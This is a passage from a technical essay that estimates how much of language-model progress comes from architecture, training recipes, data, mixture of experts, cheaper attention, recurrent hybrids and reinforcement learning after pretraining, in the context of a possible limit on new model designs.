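On the wide line, the architectural changes include rotary position encoding, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, different placement of the normalization steps, and QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys before the network compares them. But the recipes also differ in their optimizers, learning-rate schedules and initialization, none of which count as architecture. Patel and Han didn't test these changes one at a time.

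Gundlach's ablations allow a rough estimate of architecture's share. The gains from rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm multiply to about 1.8x, which is a little under half of 3.7x on a log scale. If architecture accounts for half of the recipe gain, its share of the total is around 15%. The estimate relies on loss measurements from much smaller models and ignores QK-norm, so a range of 5% to 25% seems reasonable.

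The starting date matters even more, because a grid that begins with GPT-2 leaves out the gain from the transformer. According to Gundlach's fits, an LSTM would need about 130 times as much compute to match an early transformer trained with 10^19 FLOP. If we multiply that gain by the 15x, the transformer alone accounts for 64% of the combined gain on a log scale. This combines a gain in loss with a gain in benchmark scores, so the exact percentage means little.

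### How far the result depends on the test

Models score higher on benchmarks that resemble their training data. Patel and Han found that The Pile, a 2020 corpus with 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. They suggest that patents and legal opinions do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well reverse on a test of legal or programming knowledge. Ultra-FineWeb, by contrast, ought to do best in small-scale benchmark experiments, because its creators chose their filter by training small models and checking the results.

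Better data may also explain an older comparison that a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised against Byrnes. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two 2023 model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better algorithms at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that both later families trained on The Pile, which has about 100 gigabytes of books, compared with 2.1 terabytes in Gopher's training set. Patel and Han's poor result for The Pile makes his explanation more plausible, though DeepMind may also have had a better recipe.

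The estimates of recipe gains also have weaknesses. Patel and Han tuned the peak learning rate for most recipes, but for OLMo 2 they used the values its developers had published for small models. They didn't tune other settings, and they expect the real uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars. The recipe from the 2022 model GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had done better at every smaller compute budget. They think noise in the benchmarks may be the reason. Their experiment also doesn't measure gains from better tokenizers, from handling long texts or from making a finished model cheaper to run.

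### The nanochat comparison

Byrnes made a rough split of his own, which includes the price of hardware. nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's account, training it costs about $73, while OpenAI's run in 2019 cost about $43,000. That is a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it might divide like this:

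| Source | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Optimization for the particular hardware and set-up | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

Hardware prices and most of the optimization don't change the number of operations a run needs. Excluding them leaves a 40x improvement. On a log scale, data accounts for 56% of that improvement and learning algorithms for 44%. In nanochat, those algorithms include the newer Muon optimizer and adjustable connections between layers, which count as architecture under the broad definition.

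Only the hardware factor comes from measured trends. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other three that multiply to the right total, to check whether his general view could be true. The commenter who raised the Gopher comparison also objected that the fraction of a chip's peak speed that large training runs achieve improved less than twofold between 2019 and 2025. If optimization brought only 1.5x, learning algorithms and data would together have to account for 67x. Byrnes's split therefore only weakly supports Patel and Han, even though its 5x and 8x look similar to their 3.7x and 12x.

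### Whether better data matters less in large models

Patel and Han suspect their result overstates the value of data at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so junk in the training text displaces something useful. A large model can absorb the junk and still learn the rest.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this idea. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained transformers of several sizes on each version, with many passes over the same text where necessary. (The archive came from DataComp-LM, the same project that supplied Gundlach's estimate of the gain from data.)

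The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample after enough training, and the best model was a billion-parameter one trained on all of it. Mohri and colleagues also added documents whose words were in random order. Most of these additions improved a 330-million-parameter model that was trained for long enough, presumably because it could still learn which words occur together.

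Bad text harms larger models less. Separately, filtered text runs out sooner. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run repeats thousands of times. This shortage doesn't arise when a developer has enough good text for its budget.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using a filter that keeps 13% of the text. They project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on its filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they know of, and the archive is 24,000 times larger than any sample they tested. They used no synthetic data, mixture-of-experts models or post-training, and they expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is scarce.

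Filtering still helps well above Patel and Han's scale. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. Training a billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, a hundred times Patel and Han's largest budget. The result doesn't measure how much compute the filter saved, so it can't show whether the gain is shrinking.

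Filtering is also only one difference between the 2019 and 2025 corpora. OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, is very small. At 10^19 FLOP, a well-balanced model needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply in one pass. At 10^22 FLOP, it needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes over the same pages, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four. The older corpus would therefore fall further behind as compute grew. The total gain from data since 2019 could be larger than 12x at the frontier, even if the part from filtering is smaller.

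Harder skills may also respond to better data differently than easy benchmarks do. Millidge argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that a model learns the most common patterns in its data first. Advanced mathematics is rare in ordinary web text, so a model learns it only after more common material such as celebrity gossip and forum slang. Curated data makes the mathematics common, so a much smaller model can learn it. If he is right, further improvement on ordinary web text at large scale brings very little improvement in mathematics, so well-chosen data should remain valuable for such skills. Mohri and colleagues wouldn't have seen this effect because they mainly measured loss on general text.

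Data may not keep its share of progress. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), data quality quite plausibly explains a large fraction of measured algorithmic progress, but past improvements mostly came from extracting good material that people had already produced. Filtering can't supply anything better than the best human work. Developers can go further with synthetic data or reinforcement learning, but at a higher cost. If data gains slow down, the share of progress that comes from recipes will rise even if recipes improve no faster than before.

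### Recipe changes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han have another reason to distrust their 3.7x figure. They think recipe changes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, and an experiment with small models can't detect that benefit.

Deep networks are harder to train than shallow ones because the signal that tells each parameter how to change passes backward through every layer. If each layer strengthens the signal by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 layers, and the parameters change too erratically for the network to learn. If each layer weakens it by 10%, less than a thirty-thousandth of it reaches the early layers, and they stop learning. Both effects are small in a six-layer network. Normalization and the running sum that connects a transformer's layers keep the signal's strength roughly constant.

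*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* lists more changes of this type, including QK-norm and better ways to spread tokens among the experts in a mixture of experts. The optimizer matters too, since simple ones that work on small networks fail on large ones. Millidge also warns of programming errors that do no harm until a model is big enough to use them, such as a leak that gives the network a trace of the token it is supposed to predict. He concludes that scaling works only once developers have removed all of these obstacles, and that each becomes harder to manage as models grow.

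Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of changes that matter only above a certain scale. Suppose an old recipe works as well as a new one up to 10^22 FLOP and breaks down beyond that. The new recipe's gain is 1x at 10^19 FLOP but has no finite value at 10^24, because no amount of extra compute would let the old recipe match it.

Patel and Han give no evidence that recipes from around 2019 break down in this way. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some 30,000 times the largest budget in the grid. A recipe of that age could therefore evidently complete a run up to that scale, though it is unclear how much compute it wasted. Beyond that scale, the argument is more plausible, especially for models that read very long texts. Repeating the two ends of the grid at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP would show whether the 3.7x grows, and larger runs are the first follow-up Patel and Han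 suggest.

Under a limit to known designs, a developer would keep every stabilising change already in use, but would have trouble with a model large enough to need a new one. Many of these fixes, including new normalization steps, count as architecture only on the wide line. A ban drawn there could stop a developer from using more compute to make up for lost designs, while a ban at the middle line would leave most such fixes available.

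## Measuring the architecture changes made since the transformer

A developer who accepts a limit to known designs in 2026 keeps the transformer but gives up later architectures. The gains from changes to the transformer since 2017 are the closest guide to the size of that loss. The changes that have reached the largest models are mixture of experts, more efficient forms of attention, and recurrent layers that replace attention in part of the network. Mixture of experts saves a lot of training compute. The other two mostly make a finished model cheaper to run, so estimates based on training capture little of their benefit.

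### Early comparisons of many variants

In the first years after 2017, researchers proposed dozens of modifications to the transformer, usually supported only by their own experiments. Narang and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt about 50 variants in a single codebase and compared them with a transformer of roughly 220 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either were small changes, such as a different activation function, or had originally been developed in the same codebase. The success of designs from the same codebase suggests that some published gains come from code and settings that happen to suit the new design.

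*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. The plain transformer scaled most reliably, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. A design that does better in a small experiment may therefore offer no benefit in a large model, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without the size of the models tested.

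### How a mixture of experts works

The router in a mixture of experts computes a score for each of the parallel networks, or experts, from the token's vector x. It picks the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts to process each token. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a single token. For these models, N in the rule C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters.

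Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. The router picks 12 of them for each token, and one more shared expert processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token. Such a model can store much more knowledge than a dense model with the same compute per token.

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. Developers usually counter this with a penalty for uneven loads.

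### Why estimates run from 2x to 20x

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2x gain from mixture of experts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests raising it to 3x, because a commenter pointed out refinements in DeepSeek-V3 that the 2x figure leaves out. Forethought bases its higher estimate on two studies, which give 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20.

The 7x comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. This team at Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP in the main experiments. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and balances of parameters and data for dense and mixture-of-experts models separately. At every compute budget, loss fell as they made the model sparser, down to the lowest setting they tried, in which a token uses 0.8% of the experts. Smaller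 experts also helped, up to a point. Their fitted formula is approximately

gain = (A + 0.016)^(–p), with p = 0.076·log₁₀C – 1.23 + 0.117·log₂G – 0.0167·(log₂G)²

A is the fraction of experts that a token uses and C is training compute. G, the granularity, is twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. (Tian and colleagues write only "log"; these bases reproduce their 7x and their best granularity of about 12.)

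The formula explains much of the disagreement:

| Design | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of experts active, full-size experts | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 1/32 active, full-size experts | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1/32 active, small experts (G = 12) | 4.5x | 7.2x |
| 1/64 active, small experts (G = 12) | 5.5x | 9.4x |

The first two rows are extrapolations, because Tian and colleagues tested no experts larger than G = 2 and full-size experts correspond to G = 0.5. Still, they suggest that 2x is about right for early designs with a few large experts and 7x for later designs with hundreds of small ones. DeepSeekMoE, an early model of the second kind with 16 billion parameters, matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model while using about 2.5 times fewer parameters per token.

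According to the formula, the gain from mixture of experts, the design in the third row, grows 1.26-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. This is much weaker growth than that of the transformer's lead over the LSTM, which grows 2.4-fold. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and not its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would stay roughly the same at every scale.

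Tian and colleagues tested their prediction by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Ling-mini-beta took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense model about 3.7 × 10^22, or 7.2 times as much. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss, but by the Chinchilla formula a gap of that size is equivalent to only about 20% more compute. Averaged over many benchmarks, Ling-mini-beta scored 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Ling-mini-beta led by 16 points on one coding test but trailed by 12 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, so equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability on every task.

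### The 20x estimate

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) report that a well-chosen mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute. They expect the gain to exceed 40 times when training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

Their experiments covered models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and 16 to 130 billion training tokens. Only about 1/43 of the parameters were active, so the largest possible run in that range would have used about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The 20x gain is therefore for slightly more compute than the data cover, and the 40x gain is for five orders of magnitude more. The rounded coefficients in the paper reproduce the 20x but give about 26x instead of 40x at 10^25 FLOP, so the size of the extrapolated gain is sensitive to small changes in the fit.

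At 10^20 FLOP, the two studies disagree by a factor of about four. Tian and colleagues mention that Krajewski's models were sparser, with 1/64 of the expert parameters active instead of 1/32, but in Tian's formula this raises the gain only from 4.5x to 5.5x. The studies also define granularity differently, which affects a design's label but not its performance.

A third difference, which seems more important, is that Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, while Tian and colleagues adjusted theirs to each compute budget. On Krajewski's fitted curve for dense models, loss falls so slowly that an 8% error in the reducible loss equals a 3.6-fold error in compute, which is the whole remaining gap between 5.5x and 20x. Settings that suited the dense models slightly less well could have caused such an error, though no one has shown that they did. The 7x is better supported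 because it comes with a direct comparison at nearly the relevant scale.

In 2022, Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about scale, predicting that the advantage of mixture of experts would vanish in very large models. They had trained all their models on 130 billion tokens, and both later teams attribute the result to this fixed amount of data. A mixture of experts needs more tokens than a dense model to reach its best performance, so the larger ones in Clark's experiment were undertrained.

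In Gundlach's decomposition, crediting mixture of experts with a 7x gain instead of 2x raises its share of the gains since the transformer from 30% to 55% on a log scale. The other gains counted are 3.7x from rebalancing parameters and data and 1.33x from smaller component changes. The calculation leaves out better data, and including it would lower both shares.

### When memory and time count as well

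A 7x reduction in training FLOP lowers the cost of training by less than 7x. Ling-mini-beta uses a seventh as many active parameters as the dense model, but it has nearly three times as many parameters in total, and all of them have to fit in the chips' memory.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by giving both kinds of model the same total number of parameters. At about 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP, the best mixture of experts used 20% of its parameters per token and had a loss 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's. A second dense model, trained with 1.8 times as much compute, had a loss 0.0049 lower than the mixture's. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4x.

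Even this gain required 4.6 times as many training tokens, because each token takes less arithmetic and the same compute budget therefore covers more text. When Li and colleagues instead trained the mixture repeatedly on only the dense model's data, the loss got only slightly worse, but knowledge suffered more. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on MMLU fell from 32.9 to 24.6, about what guessing would give on a test with four choices per question. A developer who is short of data therefore can't count on the full gain.

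The optimum of 20% is consistent with Tian's finding that sparser is better. Tian and colleagues fixed the compute per token and let total parameters grow, so a sparser model was also larger. When the total is fixed, a sparser model uses fewer parameters on each token, and at some point this hurts performance more than the extra training text helps.

FLOP counts also don't capture how long training takes. Chips that train a mixture of experts spend time sending tokens to the chip that holds the right expert, and they do many small multiplications, which are less efficient than a few large ones. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured the effect at Amazon. They fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters and combined it with a model of how fast a cluster of Nvidia chips can train each design.

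Sarkar and colleagues found that the sparsest design they tested was best when they counted only FLOP. On 512 chips, however, it took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse mixture they compared. The design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the one with the largest. For a cluster of 32 chips running for five days, the best choice was a less sparse model, which reached a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one could in the same time. They then trained models with up to 250 billion parameters and confirmed that designs rank differently by FLOP than by hardware time.

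These slowdowns are relative to other mixtures of experts, so we can't tell from them how much of the 7x gain a developer loses compared with a dense model. Li and colleagues included the dense model with nearly twice the compute to allow for mixtures training more slowly. If training is really that much slower, their 1.4x gain at equal size becomes a loss in chip-hours. A 7x gain would shrink to about 4x, which is still larger than any other measured gain from an architecture change since the transformer.

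### Why cheaper attention saves memory

When a language model writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store is called the key-value cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is for keys and values. A head is one of the parallel copies of the attention calculation in a layer. In the original transformer, each head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention all heads share one set, and in grouped-query attention each group of heads shares one. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list of numbers, from which the model can recover each head's keys and values.

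*GQLA* (2026) gives the dimensions for DeepSeek-V3.1: 128 heads with 128 numbers each, and a latent list of 576 numbers, 64 of them for position. At two bytes per number, the latent cache takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. With 61 layers that makes 70 KB per token, the figure DeepSeek reports for V3 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The same model with other kinds of attention would need:

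| Attention | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (multi-head) | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 400 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 25 GB |
| Latent | 576 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 31 KB | 3 GB |

A high-end chip from 2023 has 80 GB of memory. With the original attention, the cache for one user with a long document would fill five of these chips, before counting the model's parameters. With latent attention, one chip could hold the caches of 11 such users. The model also has to read the cache for every token it writes, so a smaller cache speeds up writing.

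Models in use show the same pattern. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, which both use grouped-query attention, need 516 KB and 327 KB per token. These models also differ from DeepSeek-V3 in number of layers, so the table above is the better comparison.

How much memory a design saves can depend on the hardware. If a developer splits the attention heads across eight chips, each chip needs its own copy of the whole latent list, which takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer. *GQLA* proposes a variant that can instead store eight groups, one per chip, at 640 bytes each. On four chips, each chip would hold two groups, or 1,280 bytes, so the latent form takes less memory.

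### Why the savings hardly register in training

None of this changes training compute much, because during pretraining the model processes whole passages in parallel and doesn't need a cache that grows as it generates text. Compute-equivalent gain measures loss per FLOP, and sharing keys and values doesn't lower the loss. Byrnes notes that multi-query attention made models somewhat worse, and that grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the lost quality. In Sanderson and colleagues' small models, multi-query attention had a training gain below 1x, although it shrinks the cache in the table 128-fold.

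By skipping comparisons between tokens, sparse attention does reduce arithmetic, but the saving is large only in long texts. Li and colleagues give a formula for compute per token that separates the two parts of the cost:

compute per token ≈ 2N + 4·d·S·L

N is the number of parameters, d the width of the model, S the length of the passage and L the number of layers. The second term is the cost of comparing tokens with one another. In a dense model with a width of 4,096 and the proportions that Li and colleagues use, this term adds 16% to the first when passages are 4,096 tokens long. Removing all the comparisons at no cost in quality would therefore give a training gain of at most 1.16x. With passages of 131,072 tokens, the comparisons add 520%, and removing them would cut the compute about sixfold. (The formula somewhat overstates the cost, because tokens near the start of a passage have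 little text to look back on.)

Most pretraining uses fairly short passages, while people and software agents give trained models long documents and codebases, so most of the saving comes after training. Some long-context uses would be unaffordable without this saving.

### Recurrent layers and hybrids

Recurrent layers go further and do without a growing cache. The simplest modern kind, linear attention, stores a table of numbers M. For each token it adds the product of the token's value v and key k, and it reads the table by multiplying it with a query. Since the table never grows, old entries increasingly interfere with new ones. The layers in recent hybrids therefore correct the table instead of just adding to it:

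M_t = a_t·M_(t–1) + b_t·(v_t – a_t·M_(t–1)·k_t)·k_t^T

The factor a_t, at most 1, makes old entries fade. The expression in brackets is the difference between the value the layer should store and what the faded table already returns for that key. The factor b_t sets how much of this difference to write. Gated DeltaNet layers work this way. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Moonshot's K3, lets different parts of the table fade at different speeds.

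With 128 heads of size 128, the tables of one recurrent layer hold about 2.1 million numbers. A grouped-query layer with eight groups stores as many after 1,024 tokens, so the recurrent layer needs more memory for shorter texts and far less for long ones. Because its tables have a fixed size, the recurrent layer can't keep an exact record of everything in a long text, so hybrids keep some layers of full attention.

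*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, by Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), is one of the largest controlled comparisons of architectures. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Models with only state-space layers did as well as the transformer on many tasks but worse on those that require copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid in which just 7% of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points, though benchmark points don't convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain. They predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

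Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* reports scaling experiments in which a hybrid model had a training advantage of about 1.16x over a model with latent attention in every layer. Moonshot also trained two larger models with the same recipe, each with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid came out ahead on quality. At a context of a million tokens, it needed up to 75% less cache, as expected with attention in only a quarter of its layers, and generated text up to six times as fast. The gain from this one change was therefore much larger in generation speed than in training. An independent replication at this size would be valuable.

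Reports on finished products are harder to interpret. In its Nemotron-H models (2025), which have up to 56 billion parameters, Nvidia replaced most attention layers with state-space layers. Nvidia reports that the models are about as accurate as similar-sized transformers from Alibaba and Meta, or more accurate, and up to three times as fast. Those transformers had different training data and recipes, so the comparison is better evidence of a gain in speed than of a gain in training efficiency.

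Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, has 80 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, with Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. Alibaba says that it performs about as well as the dense Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost, and handles contexts above 32,000 tokens with ten times the throughput. Mixture of experts could account for the whole saving in training cost, because Qwen3-32B uses over ten times as many parameters for each token. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the recurrent layers contributed to that saving.

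The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports a consistent but small training advantage for hybrids, about 1x to 1.2x at ordinary passage lengths. Moonshot's K3 shows that the design can work at the largest scale, but there is no published matching model with full attention throughout to compare it with.

### Text diffusion and repeated layers

Two more radical changes have much less evidence behind them. LLaDA is a text-diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to fill in masked words, using 2.3 trillion tokens, and describe it as competitive with Llama 3 8B. The comparison shows that text diffusion can work at that size, but the two models were trained on different data, so it doesn't measure a compute-equivalent gain.

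Latent reasoning often relies on repeating layers. The network passes its internal state through the same block several times before it writes a token, so it does more computation without storing more parameters. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds that each extra pass makes the model perform as if it had more parameters, but that the benefit levels off at a limit. Adding experts raises that limit and the number of passes needed to reach it.

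Repeating layers also takes compute. In the experiments, a sparser mixture of experts lowered the loss at equal compute, whereas more passes through the layers lowered it at equal parameter count but with more compute. Repeating layers therefore mainly saves memory. If that result holds for larger models, a limit that excluded latent reasoning because people can't read it would reduce training efficiency only slightly. However, the experiments measured only prediction loss, and latent steps might still help more on hard reasoning tasks.

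### Training gains and running-cost gains side by side

In the table, the cache savings and the 1.4x come from the calculations above.

| Change | Gain in training compute | Gain in running cost | Largest scale tested | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, small experts | About 7x at equal data | 7x fewer active parameters, but 2.9x more stored | 17.5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Tian and colleagues |
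| Mixture of experts, 1/64 active | 20x at 10^20 FLOP, slightly extrapolated | Not measured | 3.7 billion parameters, 130 billion tokens | Krajewski and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts, equal total parameters | About 1.4x, with 4.6x the tokens | 5x fewer active parameters, same number stored | 2 billion parameters for the 1.4x; 7 billion overall | Li and colleagues |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x to 0.93x | Cache up to 128x smaller | 110 million parameters for the training gain | Sanderson and colleagues |
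| Latent attention | No separate figure | Cache 3.6x smaller than with eight groups | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| Compressed and sparse attention | No separate figure | 3.7x less computation per token at 1 million tokens, compared with the previous model | 1.6 trillion parameters | DeepSeek |
| Hybrid with state-space layers | 2.65 benchmark points at equal data | Up to 8x faster (predicted) | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | Waleffe and colleagues |
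| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | About 1.16x | Up to 6x faster at 1 million tokens | 48 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Moonshot |

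## Adding the gains made after pretraining

Nearly all the gains measured so far are in pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the progress in leading models has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Neither needed a new architecture, so counting them lowers architecture's share of progress. They also make it matter more whether a limit covers training methods.

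### Training on checkable answers

The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding task with tests. It writes a group of attempts, often 16, and the program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. GRPO also divides these scores by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

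Reinforcement learning after pretraining, like pretraining itself, changes only the values of the parameters. Longer reasoning at run time changes no parameters, because the same network just generates more tokens. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ordinary Qwen2.5 transformers with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All of them got better at maths with no change of architecture.

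### The estimate of about 10x

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to find the compute that would give o1's score, then divided it by GPT-4o's actual compute. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They repeated the calculation for two sets of competition maths problems and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

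The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so very little of this gain comes from ordinary scaling. Ho and Berg think the gain plausibly exceeds the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is consistent with the 9.6x transformer gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from past models, but not with the 352x from Gundlach's experiments.

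Each pairing of models is partly a guess. Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and they say that o3, a later OpenAI model, may well be built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Their curve also doesn't account for improvements in pretraining among the older GPT models. Those improvements make compute look more effective than it is, so the estimate for reasoning would be too low.

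The choice of benchmarks also gives reasoning models an advantage, since most of the benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

The biggest omission is the cost of running the model. A model with ten times the pretraining compute, divided evenly between size and data, would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so an answer of the same length would cost about 3.2 times as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without its "extended thinking" mode, which multiplies the number by another 10 to 20. So 10x may be a fair measure of the saving in training, but the cost of the extra tokens in every answer offsets part of it.

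### How much comes from longer outputs

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and found that the two contributed about equally. Splitting a 10x gain evenly on a log scale gives 3.2x for each. But 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking already writes longer answers than 3.5 Sonnet, so the half attributed to reasoning training includes some of the benefit of length.

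The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025 by plotting each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, using the same data and the same assumption about the pair. The points for 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, and 3.5 Sonnet falls slightly below it. The vertical gap between 3.5 Sonnet and the line is the gain from training at equal output length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

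| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Part from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord measures his split in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measure theirs in the logarithm of compute, so the two aren't directly comparable. Ord's split also relies on one pair of models and a few data points, and its straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%. Still, his correction addresses a real flaw, and the direction of the result seems right.

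Training contributed to the second column as well as the small first one, because reasoning training taught the model to make good use of outputs up to 30 times as long. 3.5 Sonnet would probably have gained much less from the same extra tokens, so the gains in the second column depend on both the training and the tokens. A developer barred from reasoning training could lose most of the gains in both columns, while one who is allowed to use it but can't afford long answers would lose only those in the second.

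The gain also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested models before and after reinforcement learning. In most cases, especially in maths, the trained model was more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. By the second measure, the compute-equivalent gain would be below 1x. One of the exceptions was BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved. Training raised the single-attempt score on it from 3.8% to 9.9% and the chance of at least one success from 34% to 51%.

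These results matter for whether reinforcement learning can replace better pretraining. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, its benefit should run out once the model reliably uses the best solutions it already has. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. These strategies may not be new, because 16 attempts would miss many rare ones, and Cheng and colleagues' theory explains wider coverage without any new strategies.

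### The claim that OpenAI reused one base model

Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. They attribute all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. If they are right, new architectures contributed nothing to those gains on any of the three lines, because changing a pretrained network's architecture would normally mean training a new base model.

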